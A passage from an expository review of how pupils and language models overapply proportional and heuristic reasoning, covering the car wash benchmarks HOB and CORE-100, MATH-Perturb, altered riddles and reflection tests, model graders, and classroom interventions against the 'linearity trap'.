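| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | Never |
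| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

The need for the car lowered the score in all seven models, by an average of between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model, but in six of them this was not enough to outweigh the short distance. Qwen3-32B, for example, recommended walking to the car wash until the distance reached somewhere between 1 and 2 km. The purpose of the trip evidently affected these six models' answers, but they weighed it against the distance when it alone should have determined the answer.

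GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving at every distance. Li and colleagues argue that it was right only because its preference for walking is weak, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. They note that its car wash score still falls as the distance grows, whereas a model governed by the constraint would score the same at every distance. This argument is weaker than the one about the other six, because a person who knows that the car must be there has a second reason to drive if the car wash is 10 km away, and could reasonably be more confident. The high correlations between the car wash and coffee shop curves (0.80 to 0.97) are not strong evidence either, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate.

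A related question better supports their reading. When the errand was to replace a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away, GPT-OSS-120B favoured walking in two of six wordings. Its performance also depended on how researchers asked. In Opper's test, where it had to give a reason with its choice, it said "drive" in only one of ten attempts.

The sweeps measure immediate answers, because the models could not write anything before choosing. That may explain why GPT-OSS-20B still favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 km away, which it would be unlikely to recommend if it could write out its reasoning first. The car wash and the coffee shop also differ in more than the need for a car, so they are only a loosely matched pair.

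### From one question to five hundred

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts, which they call the Heuristic Override Benchmark or HOB, and gave them to 14 models. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated requirement rules out the obvious choice. The requirements are of five kinds:

- Presence: something has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- Capability: the chosen means cannot do the job, like carrying a sofa on foot.
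- Validity: a precondition fails, as when a car has a flat tyre.
- Scope: a business doesn't offer the service, like tyre repair at a petrol station.
- Procedure: a step or a time window is missed, as when a shop is closed.

On average, models answered 84.2% of these 142 prompts correctly. Presence was by far the hardest kind, at 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for the others. Stronger cues also led to more errors. In 19 scenarios written with three cue strengths, accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue, such as a car wash "literally 50 meters from my front door", and 84.3% with a weak one, such as a car wash two miles away.

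HOB also has versions in which the requirement no longer applies. Average accuracy on these was 73.9%, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on them than on the prompts with a requirement. Llama 4 Scout fell from 80.8% to 51.9%. Models may often choose the more cautious action by default, but the paired versions differ too much to establish this. In one pair, the first version has the user getting a car washed before a road trip tomorrow, and the second has the user picking up a gift card from the car wash counter for a friend's birthday. Paired versions differ by about ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs that Li and colleagues checked met the standard they later adopted for close matching.

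Another set of HOB prompts was meant to test whether models do better when the requirement is explicit. But the explicit version of the car wash prompt asks how to get the car to the car wash instead of whether to walk or drive. Because this is a different question, doing better on it would not show that the model had become better at noticing the requirement.

### A hundred closely matched pairs

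Li and colleagues then built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ in a single fact. In one pair, only the word "couch" changes, to "lamp". A person can carry a lamp home on foot but not a couch. The two versions of a scenario differ in length by a quarter of a word on average and by two words at most.

To decide which pairs to keep, five people rated each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario. At least four of the five had to prefer the same action, and that preference had to reverse when the fact changed. Two other people compared the versions side by side to confirm that nothing else had changed. The researchers fixed these rules and the final set of scenarios before showing any scenario to a model. They relaxed the requirement that the texts sound natural after seeing how strictly people rated them.

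Having people check the pairs makes a difference. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the pairs a language model flagged in tests of grammar raised other models' accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, whereas removing the same number at random had no effect. A model used as a checker tends to reject the pairs that other models find hard.

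Ten models answered each CORE-100 question seven times in July 2026, choosing between two labelled actions. The special method here is the action that meets the requirement, such as driving.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | How much p_A flatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.055 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 0.043 |
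| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.099 |
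| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | 0.03 |

Every model over-corrected more often than it missed a real requirement, so a test that included only problems with the requirement would have overstated how well all ten performed. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement and would have come first on such a test. It comes fourth here because it also chose the cautious action in 18% of its answers when the requirement was gone. The order of the top few models is uncertain, though. The 95% interval for selectivity is 0.74 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.82 to 0.92 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

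Only DeepSeek V4 Pro has a higher selectivity than the raters, and the difference is too small to show that it does better than people. The raters' figure is also too high, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the set excludes scenarios on which the raters disagreed.

Going by the action chosen most often in each version, Claude Opus 4.6 switched correctly in 81 pairs and chose the cautious action in both versions of the other 19. Llama 4 Scout switched correctly in 41 pairs, chose the cautious action in both versions of 39 and the convenient one in both versions of 19, and got one pair backwards. This made it wrong on 20 of the versions with a requirement and 40 of those without. If errors on the two versions had been unrelated, about 8 pairs (0.20 × 0.40 × 100) would have come out backwards. Only one did, which suggests that the model leaned towards one action in each scenario, and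 that the changed fact shifted it in the right direction, but often not enough to change its most frequent choice. The car wash sweeps showed the same pattern.

Car wash problems, which require something to be present, remained hard for some models. Pooled over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for these 16 scenarios and at least 0.92 for every other kind. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of its answers to the presence scenarios, but its accuracy on the other kinds rounded to 1.00. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time on the presence scenarios as well as the others.

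Two extra versions of each scenario help explain why models miss requirements. One adds a clause that states the obstacle, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". The other adds an irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's light gray fabric cover. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference to accuracy. Compared with it, the relevant clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. These models could use the fact when the prompt stated it, so at least some of their errors came from failing to recall it without that help.

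Over-correction is harder to interpret in CORE-100 than in the track pair. If two runners start together and one runs three times as fast, the faster runner cannot have run 40 laps when the other has run 30. In CORE-100, however, someone who drives to fetch a lamp still gets the lamp. Raters preferred to walk, and the researchers left out scenarios in which both actions seemed equally acceptable, but driving to fetch a lamp is a much less serious mistake than walking to fetch a couch. Selectivity counts the two errors equally. A developer might reasonably prefer a model that is sometimes too cautious, but that preference would not make the model better at recognising when caution is needed.

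The forced choice between two actions is another limitation, because naming both options shows the model which decision is at issue and prevents it from giving the qualified advice it might give a user. Offering 40 and 90 as the possible answers to the track problem would likewise alert a solver to a second possibility. Very few Flemish pupils changed their minds when shown both answers to the paint problem, but models might respond differently. The forced choice does rule out third answers, and it lets a simple program read the choice instead of an automated grader that might misjudge it.

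Pairs also make contamination easier to detect. The car wash question was widely discussed before Li and colleagues collected their answers, so some models may have learned that the answer is "drive". A model that had learned only this would answer "drive" to both versions, and the mistake would count as over-correction.

### Changing the method in competition problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to problems that need more mathematics than everyday errands and lap counts. It uses 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two versions of each problem, each with a small edit. The simple edit changes the answer but leaves the method intact, while the hard edit changes the answer and makes the original method fail.

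In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the answer is the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in 10 of them the three are consecutive, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a specific order, and the answer is now the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be in any of 10 seats, with the other two on either side in either order, so 20 choices qualify and the probability is 20/720, or 1/36.

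Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reasoned that the three must be sitting together and answered 1/12, which ignores the order. It got the problem right in half of its 20 attempts, and this error accounted for 30% of its mistakes.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of them. For the edited problems, it also gives accuracy when the model was first given the original problem with its solution.

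| Model | Original | Simple edit | Simple edit, solution shown | Hard edit | Hard edit, solution shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 94.6 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 88.2 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 43.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
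| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |

The simple edits serve as a control. On these, o1-mini did as well as on the original problems, so it had not just memorised the answers. But its accuracy fell by 16.5 points on the hard edits.

This drop does not measure how often o1-mini kept using the old method, because the hard edits also need more advanced mathematics. A model could reject the old method and still fail to find one that works. A fairer comparison would pair each hard edit with an equally difficult problem that the original method solves. Unequal difficulty is hardly an issue in the track pair, since adding 10 to 30 and multiplying 30 by 3 are both trivial for a language model.

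Huang and colleagues read 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to carried-over methods. On 56 problems, o1-mini failed the hard edit after solving at least one easier version. If the 40% applied to all 56, carried-over methods would explain about 22 errors, or 8% of the 279 problems, which is half of the drop. This estimate could easily be far off because it is based on so few errors.

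A cruder measure is how often a wrong answer to the hard edit matches the right answer to the original problem. The two matched in 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors and 14 of GPT-4o's 169. This measure misses every case where applying the old method to the new problem gives a different wrong number.

Showing the original solution helped most models considerably on the simple edits, where they could follow the same steps, but much less on the hard edits. With the solution, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had gotten wrong without it, but failed 24 it had gotten right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the solution provides useful mathematics but also leads models to copy a method that no longer works.

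Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model's answer to the same problem can vary between attempts. The researchers did not report how many answers changed when a model tried the hard edits twice without any help. They compared the original solution with the solution to a random problem from the same branch of mathematics, and the original was nearly always more useful. On the hard edits, GPT-4o scored 43.0% with the original solution and 37.3% with a random one. An outdated method therefore seems to guide models better than an unrelated one, even if it misleads them on some problems.

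### Shortcuts that pass a paired test

A model that had learned to add when a problem contains "equally fast" and to multiply when it contains "times as fast" would get every track pair right, and its selectivity would be 1.

More versions can test whether a solver relies on the phrasing or on the relation between the quantities. Suppose Ellen and Kim start together and run equally fast, but on different tracks, and Kim's laps are a third as long as Ellen's. When Ellen has run 5 laps, Kim has run 15, so when Ellen has run 30, Kim has run 90. A solver that takes "equally fast" as a cue for adding would answer 40. In another version, Kim usually runs three times as fast as Ellen, but today they run equally fast and Ellen started later. If Kim has again run 15 laps when Ellen has run 5, Kim will have run 40 when Ellen has run 30. A solver that takes "times as fast" as a cue for multiplying would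 answer 90.

A solver that gets all four versions right is not using either phrase in this way, but it might be using another cue that stays the same in all four versions. Li and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to behaviour. When they say a model is right for the wrong reason, they mean only that its answer does not change when the requirement is removed.

Jiang and Zhai point out that their problems about people in a line contain a shortcut of this sort. Each question asks about the two people at the ends. Only one statement mentions the person at the front, and it places them in front of someone else, so that statement is enough to answer the question. A model that finds this shortcut can answer correctly about a line of a thousand people, in both versions, without working out the order of the other 998.

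## Reading a method from a wrong answer

A solver who answers 90 to the track problem has almost certainly multiplied by 3, while a solver who answers 50 may just have added the three numbers in the text. Only the 90 is evidence that the solver overused proportional reasoning, so a researcher has to record which wrong answer each solver gave.

### Three categories of answer

Van Dooren and colleagues classified answers as correct, proportional errors or other errors. Calculation slips did not change the category, so a pupil who writes "3 × 30 = 80" for the track problem has still made a proportional error.

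This rule keeps differences in arithmetic skill from being mistaken for differences in method. Suppose half of the pupils in each of two grades reason by proportion, but the younger ones miscalculate 20% of the time and the older ones 4%. A researcher who counted only the exact answer 90 would find proportional errors in 40% of the younger pupils and 48% of the older ones, and might conclude that proportional reasoning was more common in the older grade. The rule works only if pupils show their working, because an answer of 80 alone could come from several calculations.

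"Other errors" is a mixed category of blanks, guesses and wrong methods that nobody expected. To sort such answers, Czech researchers collected every wrong number that 6,203 pupils gave for three equations with a missing number. A wrong number that turns up more often than guessing would explain probably comes from a definite procedure, so the researchers worked out which procedures could produce each frequent wrong number. They identified six strategies from two of the equations and checked them against the same pupils' answers to the third. The strategies also predicted how well pupils did on a mathematics test three years later.

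The same approach could work with a language model that answers a problem many times, but the model may often give the same wrong number because it has memorised the answer to a published version. Changing the numbers in the problem helps to distinguish memorisation from a wrong method. If Kim has run 20 laps when Ellen has run 5, and Ellen goes on to 35, the right answer is 50 and proportional reasoning gives 140. A model that still answers 40 or 90 is probably repeating an answer to the original problem.

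Errors that cluster on one predictable answer suggest a shortcut, while errors spread over many answers look more like noise. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a language model, following Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023). The 2023 study used questions like those in the cognitive reflection test, a psychological test in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer, or lure. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the lure is 10 cents.

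| Solver | Correct (%) | Lure (%) | Other error (%) | Lures as a share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 | 89 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 | 15 | 84 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 | 37 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-3 did much worse than people but made much the same kind of error. ChatGPT-3.5 did better than people, and most of its errors were different from theirs. Still, 37% of its errors matched the human kind, far more than chance would produce, because an open question has many possible wrong answers.

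A model's typical error can also change during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tracked two sizes of OLMo3 on 200 variants of each reflection problem. After enough training, the larger model kept switching between the lure and the right answer. The smaller one continued to give mostly the lure on the bat-and-ball and lily pad problems.

### Numbers that keep the methods apart

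A wrong answer identifies a method only if other likely methods give different answers. In the track problem, a is Ellen's first count, b is Kim's first count, and c is Ellen's later count. The table compares the numbers from the Flemish test with those from another published version (4, 8 and 12).

| Method | Calculation | Numbers 5, 15, 30 | Numbers 4, 8, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the difference (right) | c + (b − a) | 40 | 16 |
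| Use proportion | c × b/a | 90 | 24 |
| Add all three numbers | a + b + c | 50 | 24 |
| Subtract the difference | c − (b − a) | 20 | 8 |
| Repeat Kim's first count | b | 15 | 8 |

The Flemish numbers are a good choice because each of the five methods gives a different answer. If the numbers were 4, 8 and 12, an answer of 24 could come from using proportion or from adding all three numbers, and an answer of 8 would be just as ambiguous.

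The collision at 24 is easy to check for in advance. If b = ka and c = ma, proportion gives kma and adding everything gives (1 + k + m)a. The two agree when km = 1 + k + m, or equivalently (k − 1)(m − 1) = 2. If both ratios are whole numbers, this happens only when one is 2 and the other is 3. The version Memiş gave to three chatbots used 2, 4 and 6, so it has the same flaw. Their answer of 12 could have come from either method, but their explanations showed which one they used.

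A worse flaw in a problem is that a wrong method can give the right answer. This cannot happen with the additive and proportional methods in the track problem unless Kim had no lead (b = a) or Ellen has run no further (c = a), because only then does the additive answer, c + (b − a), equal the proportional answer, c × b/a. But it can happen in the quiz problem, where points double every round. If a player has 4 points after round 1, both doubling and proportional reasoning give 8 points after round 2. The Flemish version avoids this by asking about rounds 2 and 6.

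Well-chosen wrong options in a multiple-choice test can also show which method a pupil used. The Czech School Inspectorate describes a question from TIMSS, an international mathematics test, with the options 17, 11, 7 and 5. An equation that fits these options is 3 + 8 = □ + 6, where the right answer is 5. A pupil who reads the equals sign as an instruction to calculate what is on its left would choose 11, and many Czech pupils did. A pupil who adds all the numbers would choose 17.

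However, showing the options changes the task, because the solver no longer has to produce the answer. Yang and colleagues tested Jev, a model that chooses among listed options without writing any reasoning, on 150 reflection questions. It chose the right answer 99% of the time. It also got 96% of the control versions right, in which the obvious answer is correct, so it was not just avoiding obvious answers. But the researchers point out that Jev only had to check each option against the question. For example, if the ball costs 5 cents, the bat costs $1.05 and the total is $1.10, as the question states.

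### When the shortcut leads away from proportion

In the reflection problems about doubling, such as the one about whiskey barrels, proportional reasoning gives the tempting wrong answer. In another version, the number of people infected by a virus doubles every day, and the whole city is infected in 6 days. Half the city is infected after 5 days, but proportional reasoning gives 3.

*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* reversed this trap in 2024. In the altered problems, the number of infected people grows by the same amount each day, so infecting half the city takes about 3 days if hardly anyone is infected at the start. This makes the proportional answer right and the famous answer, 5, wrong. Under the Flemish scheme, that 5 would count as one of the "other errors", even though it is the most informative mistake possible here. Researchers therefore have to list the likely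 wrong methods separately for each problem.

Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, averaged 12.5% accuracy on these problems. Two researchers read every solution, and a third settled their disagreements. Depending on the model, 72% to 86% of the answers treated the growth as exponential. The study reports in one place that 51.4% of errors kept the original solution and ended in the original answer, and in another that 51.4% of the answers that assumed exponential growth did so. Under either description, fewer than half of all answers, about 41% to 45%, repeated the original answer.

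Of GPT-4's answers that assumed exponential growth, 82.7% ended in the original number, compared with 31.8% for ChatGPT 3.5. Most of ChatGPT 3.5's misreadings therefore led to some other number, and the researchers could recognise them only from the written working. A program that searched for the original number would have greatly underestimated how often ChatGPT 3.5 assumed doubling.

The study also altered other reflection problems. In one set, people who had worked together now walk together, so the distance doesn't depend on the number of people, just as the length of a piece of music doesn't depend on the number of musicians. In 52.8% of the errors on this set, the models still used the number of people in the calculation. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, averaged only 10% on the three kinds of altered problem, and 82.5% of its wrong answers repeated the original solution.

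In a separate experiment, the researchers changed only the numbers in the doubling problems, for example from doubling to tripling. They attributed at least 93% of the five models' errors to wrong steps and the rest to calculation. Among people, 82% of errors were calculation slips. The comparison is weak because the people were five colleagues who each solved a fifth of the problems, but it suggests that the rule about slips matters more for people than for models.

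All six models behind these results date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with newer ones. The closest later study, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday follows Sunday.

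Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered riddles and altered versions of them without extended reasoning. They solved 84.9% of the riddles and 50.7% of the altered versions, while 100 people solved 50.5% and 80.5%. The models used a trick interpretation in 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles. Overall, they used trick interpretations on 82.7% of the riddles and 49.7% of the altered versions, a difference (selectivity) of 33 percentage points. People used them on 63.3% and 11.6%, a difference of about 52 points.

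The question "How is this possible?" suggests a trick, so it is reasonable for a model to look for one, though people who read the same question mostly answered literally. Having memorised the riddles also affected the models' answers. Fascendini and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models did better on riddles they had memorised and worse on altered versions of those riddles, as expected if they were recalling the solution.

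The researchers had planned to accept one answer per item, assuming that each riddle required a trick and each altered version required a literal reading. They then found that some riddles had valid literal answers and some altered versions had valid inventive ones, so they accepted those answers too and judged the method separately from the answer.

A reasoning model's written working sometimes shows where it replaces the given problem with a familiar one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) includes a simple card-guessing problem, but the models assumed a more complicated setup with two cards and solved that instead.

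### Problems with no exact answer

Van Dooren and colleagues report that, in several studies, more than 90% of pupils at the end of primary school gave the proportional answer, 170 seconds, to the problem about John running a kilometre. They also describe a similar problem in which a shop sells 312 Christmas cards in December, and the task is to estimate how many it will sell in January, February and March together. Proportional reasoning gives 936.

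A pupil who answers 170 may believe that John could run that time, or may only think that a teacher wants that answer. Reusser and Stebler showed in 1997 that some pupils give the proportional answer even though they realise it doesn't fit. To find out which is the case, a researcher could allow answers such as "more than 170" or "impossible to know", or ask afterwards whether John would really manage it, but either step gives pupils a hint that something is wrong with the obvious answer.

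A similar doubt applies to language models. A model may calculate an absurd result because its processing doesn't detect the absurdity, or because its training and instructions favour giving a number anyway. Some evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who altered more than 1,000 mathematics problems so that each contained a flaw. In one, Zaid spends two thirds of his $6,000 salary on rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives his daughter $700, which would leave him with −$200.

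Nineteen models received the original and altered problems. Each reply to an altered problem scored 1 if it identified and explained the flaw, 0.5 if it did so partly, and 0 if it missed the flaw.

| Model | Accuracy on original problems | Score on flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-Reasoning | 0.942 | 0.891 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.959 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4o | 0.863 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.894 | 0.267 |

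Skill at solving problems evidently did not guarantee skill at detecting flaws in them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved more of the original problems than GPT-4o but detected far fewer flaws.

The researchers then took absurd phrases from the problems, such as "there are 2.5 people", and asked models whether the phrases made sense on their own. General-purpose and reasoning models usually recognised that they didn't, so lack of knowledge can't explain all of these models' failures. Several of the mathematics models did noticeably worse.

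The researchers also told two small models to solve the problems "with criticism". Qwen2.5-7B's score on flawed problems rose from 44% to 67%, while its accuracy on the originals fell from 88.4% to 87.0%. The other, a reasoning model, improved less on flawed problems, from 63% to 70%. One sentence can't have taught Qwen2.5-7B what a negative amount of money means. Many of its earlier answers must have depended on what it seemed to be asked to do, which resembles a pupil's compliance more than a mistaken belief.

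These problems are related to, but different from, the one about John's kilometre, because most of them contain a false assumption or a contradiction rather than missing information. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, did the scoring, which the researchers acknowledge makes the scores less stable. The tested models are no longer current.

*Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) provides a clearer case of models giving wrong answers on request. It had models take reflection tests while playing particular people. On one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the lure 25.5% of the time, compared with 41.1% for people, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question correctly. Turning off extended reasoning removed most of the lure answers in Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which suggests that haste didn't cause them. Perhaps the models used the extra reasoning to work out what their character would get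 wrong. A researcher who saw only the answers might have concluded that these models fall for the lure.

### Right answers by wrong routes

Sorting wrong answers can't reveal a faulty method that happens to produce a right answer. To look for such cases, Boye and Moëll (2025), in *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, gave eight models 50 new word problems and graded all 400 solutions by hand. Of the 211 solutions with the right answer, 21, or about one in ten, used faulty reasoning.

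One problem asks whether the numbers 1 to 12 can be placed on the edges of a cube, one on each edge, so that the four edges of every face have the same sum. Each edge belongs to two faces, so the six sums total 2 × 78 = 156, and each must be 26. Several models concluded that this was possible just because 156 is divisible by 6. The conclusion is correct, but divisibility doesn't prove it, because some other sets of twelve numbers also pass this test and can't be arranged that way. Only o3-mini gave a complete solution. When the only answers are "possible" and "impossible", faulty reasoning can easily lead to the right one, since even a guess has an even chance of being right. In the track problem, a faulty method is less likely to give the correct answer of 40.

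Six other solutions had sound reasoning but a wrong final answer because of a small calculation error. Boye and Moëll recorded them separately, whereas under the Flemish rule these solutions would count as correct.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) classified the individual steps in five small open models' solutions to altered puzzles. Fewer than 6% of steps showed what they call "fortuitous correctness", in which a false premise leads to a true conclusion. This rate can't be compared directly with Boye and Moëll's, because a solution has many steps and one lucky step can be enough to hide a mistake.

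### When the written steps are not the method

A researcher who reads a model's working to find its method assumes that the working describes what produced the answer. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 showed that this can be false. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) documents the opposite mismatch, in which the written steps are correct but the final answer contradicts them. Suppose a model writes that Kim stays 10 laps ahead and then answers 90. Under the Flemish rule, the answer would be scored as correct because of the working. For a model, it seems safer to record the method in the working and the final answer separately, since they may come from different processes.

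An experiment with Jev shows how a model can have the right information and not use it. Yang and colleagues gave Jev simple games in which the best of three actions depends on what a rational opponent will do. In the games of interest, the action with the highest average payoff is the wrong choice, because the opponent will play a move that gives that action a poor payoff. Jev chose correctly only 33% of the time, and in most of its errors it chose the action with the highest average payoff.

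When the researchers asked in a separate query what the opponent would do, Jev was right 90% of the time. Yet its own choices were no more accurate in games where it had predicted the opponent correctly (32%) than in games where it had not (35%). When the researchers added its prediction to the game description, accuracy rose to 94%. When the prediction was wrong, Jev still followed it in 24 of 26 cases.

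The same intervention could test whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes out. If the model has written that Kim is 10 laps ahead, a researcher can change the 10 to 12 and let the model continue. An answer of 42 would show that the answer depends on that step. If the model still answers 40, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model may have corrected the altered step or ignored it.

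### Graders that make the same mistake

Researchers often use a language model to grade other models' answers, and the grader may make the same mistake. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that closely resembles the towels problem. Five shirts take 4 hours to dry in the sun, and the question is how long 20 shirts take. Two responses both answer 16 hours, and a panel of three model graders must decide which is better.

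One grader preferred the response it found clearer. Another called the responses equally good "under linear assumption". Only the third pointed out that shirts dry at the same time, so the answer is 4 hours and both responses are wrong. The second and third graders both voted for a tie, one because it accepted both answers and the other because it rejected both. The panel's final verdict was a tie for the right reason, but counting the first votes would not have distinguished the two reasons.

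A grader can also make mistakes because of what researchers tell it. Li and colleagues tested this with 480 answers to CORE-100, their set of closely matched pairs. A simple program had already identified the action chosen in each answer. GPT-5.4 then graded the answers twice. With a neutral rubric containing only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with the program every time.

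The other rubric also described the hidden requirement (for example, that a drive-through requires a vehicle) and used the same description for both versions of a pair. This caused no trouble on the 360 answers where the requirement applied, but on the 120 where it did not, the grader marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong. The other 24 answers (20% of the 120) had wrongly applied the requirement. The grader's marks would put that figure at 119 (99%) and make almost any model seem unable to tell the two versions apart.

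This doesn't affect the main CORE-100 results, which come from the program. But the grader for HOB, the researchers' earlier benchmark, was given the requirement. People who regraded a sample agreed with the grader on 89% to 97% of answers where the requirement applied, but on only 75% to 87% where it had been removed. The models' average accuracy of 73.9% on HOB's versions without a requirement may therefore be too low.

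Numerical answers avoid much of this difficulty, because a program can sort answers of 40, 90 and 50 without interpreting the problem about runners. Judging the reasoning is harder to automate. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that a language model agreed with people about 96% of the time when it checked final answers, but only 71% of the time when it classified errors in the steps.

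## What helps learners, and for how long

Researchers have tried to stop learners from overusing proportional reasoning, with help ranging from a one-page hint to five months of lessons. Most of this help improved pupils' answers while they were receiving it. Fewer researchers tested the same pupils again later or checked whether the help had made them worse at ordinary proportional problems.

### Hints and feedback

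Sketches and ready-made drawings made no significant difference in the Flemish group tests of 1998, so the researchers tried stronger help with pupils of the same ages. *Linearitetsfælden* (Laursen, 2008), a Danish review of the researchers' book on the subject, describes two kinds. One was a pair of contradictory arguments meant to make pupils doubt the proportional answer. The other was a set of drawings on squared paper, which let pupils compare areas by counting squares.

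Pavlin-Bernardić and Mateša report that the squared paper had a small effect and that the arguments helped only the 15- and 16-year-olds. Pupils also did worse on the proportional problems, because they had begun to doubt proportional reasoning where it was correct. The arguments were about volume and the test problems were about area, so pupils learned that proportional reasoning can fail, but not what to do instead.

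Pavlin-Bernardić and Mateša tested more direct help in their own experiment with 122 psychology students. Before the test, three of the four groups worked on one area problem and one volume problem. One group received drawings with these problems. Another chose between two invented students' solutions, one proportional and one not, and then briefly discussed the right answers with the experimenter. The third group received both kinds of help.

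| Help before the test | Area problems solved (of 5) | Volume problems solved (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Drawings | 2.48 | 1.87 |
| Two solutions to choose from | 2.37 | 1.70 |
| Both | 3.32 | 2.10 |

Each kind of help made a significant difference, but having both was not significantly better than having one. Students who had only the two solutions to choose from solved fewer than half of the problems, even though they had discussed the right answers minutes earlier.

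In the printed version of one warm-up problem, 50 apple trees fit in a square orchard with sides of 20 m, and the question is how many fit in one with sides of 200 m. The answer is 5,000, but the solution presented as correct swaps the 50 and the 20 and gets 320. If the students saw this version, the help may have been less useful than it could have been.

All four groups scored almost perfectly on the three proportional problems. This is weak evidence against over-correction, because the published example asks how many sandwiches a worker makes in 8 hours. That problem doesn't resemble one about an enlarged figure, so learners would be unlikely to square a number when solving it.

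Another Croatian experiment, with 121 secondary school pupils in Zagreb, had better controls. Pupils took two tests, a day or two apart, each with six proportional problems about the perimeter of an enlarged or reduced figure and six non-proportional problems about its area. Just before the second test, about half of the pupils got back their answers to the first three problems with the correct answers, and had to work out where they had gone wrong. Nobody told them that there were two kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

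| Group | Area, first test | Area, second test | Perimeter, first test | Perimeter, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 7.9 | 25.5 | 91.2 | 75.2 |
| No feedback | 7.5 | 4.8 | 93.3 | 97.5 |

Feedback more than tripled the pupils' success rate on area problems, but their success rate on perimeter problems fell by almost as much as it rose on area problems. The average of the two rates (balanced accuracy) on the second test was about 50%, compared with 51% for pupils without feedback. After the feedback, the most common mistake on perimeter problems was treating them as non-proportional.

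Some pupils could not correct either of their two area answers even when they saw the right ones. On the second test they solved only 4.2% of the area problems, about as few as the pupils without feedback. They also solved only 77.1% of the perimeter problems. They seem to have learned to distrust proportional reasoning without learning what to use instead.

### When drawing makes things worse

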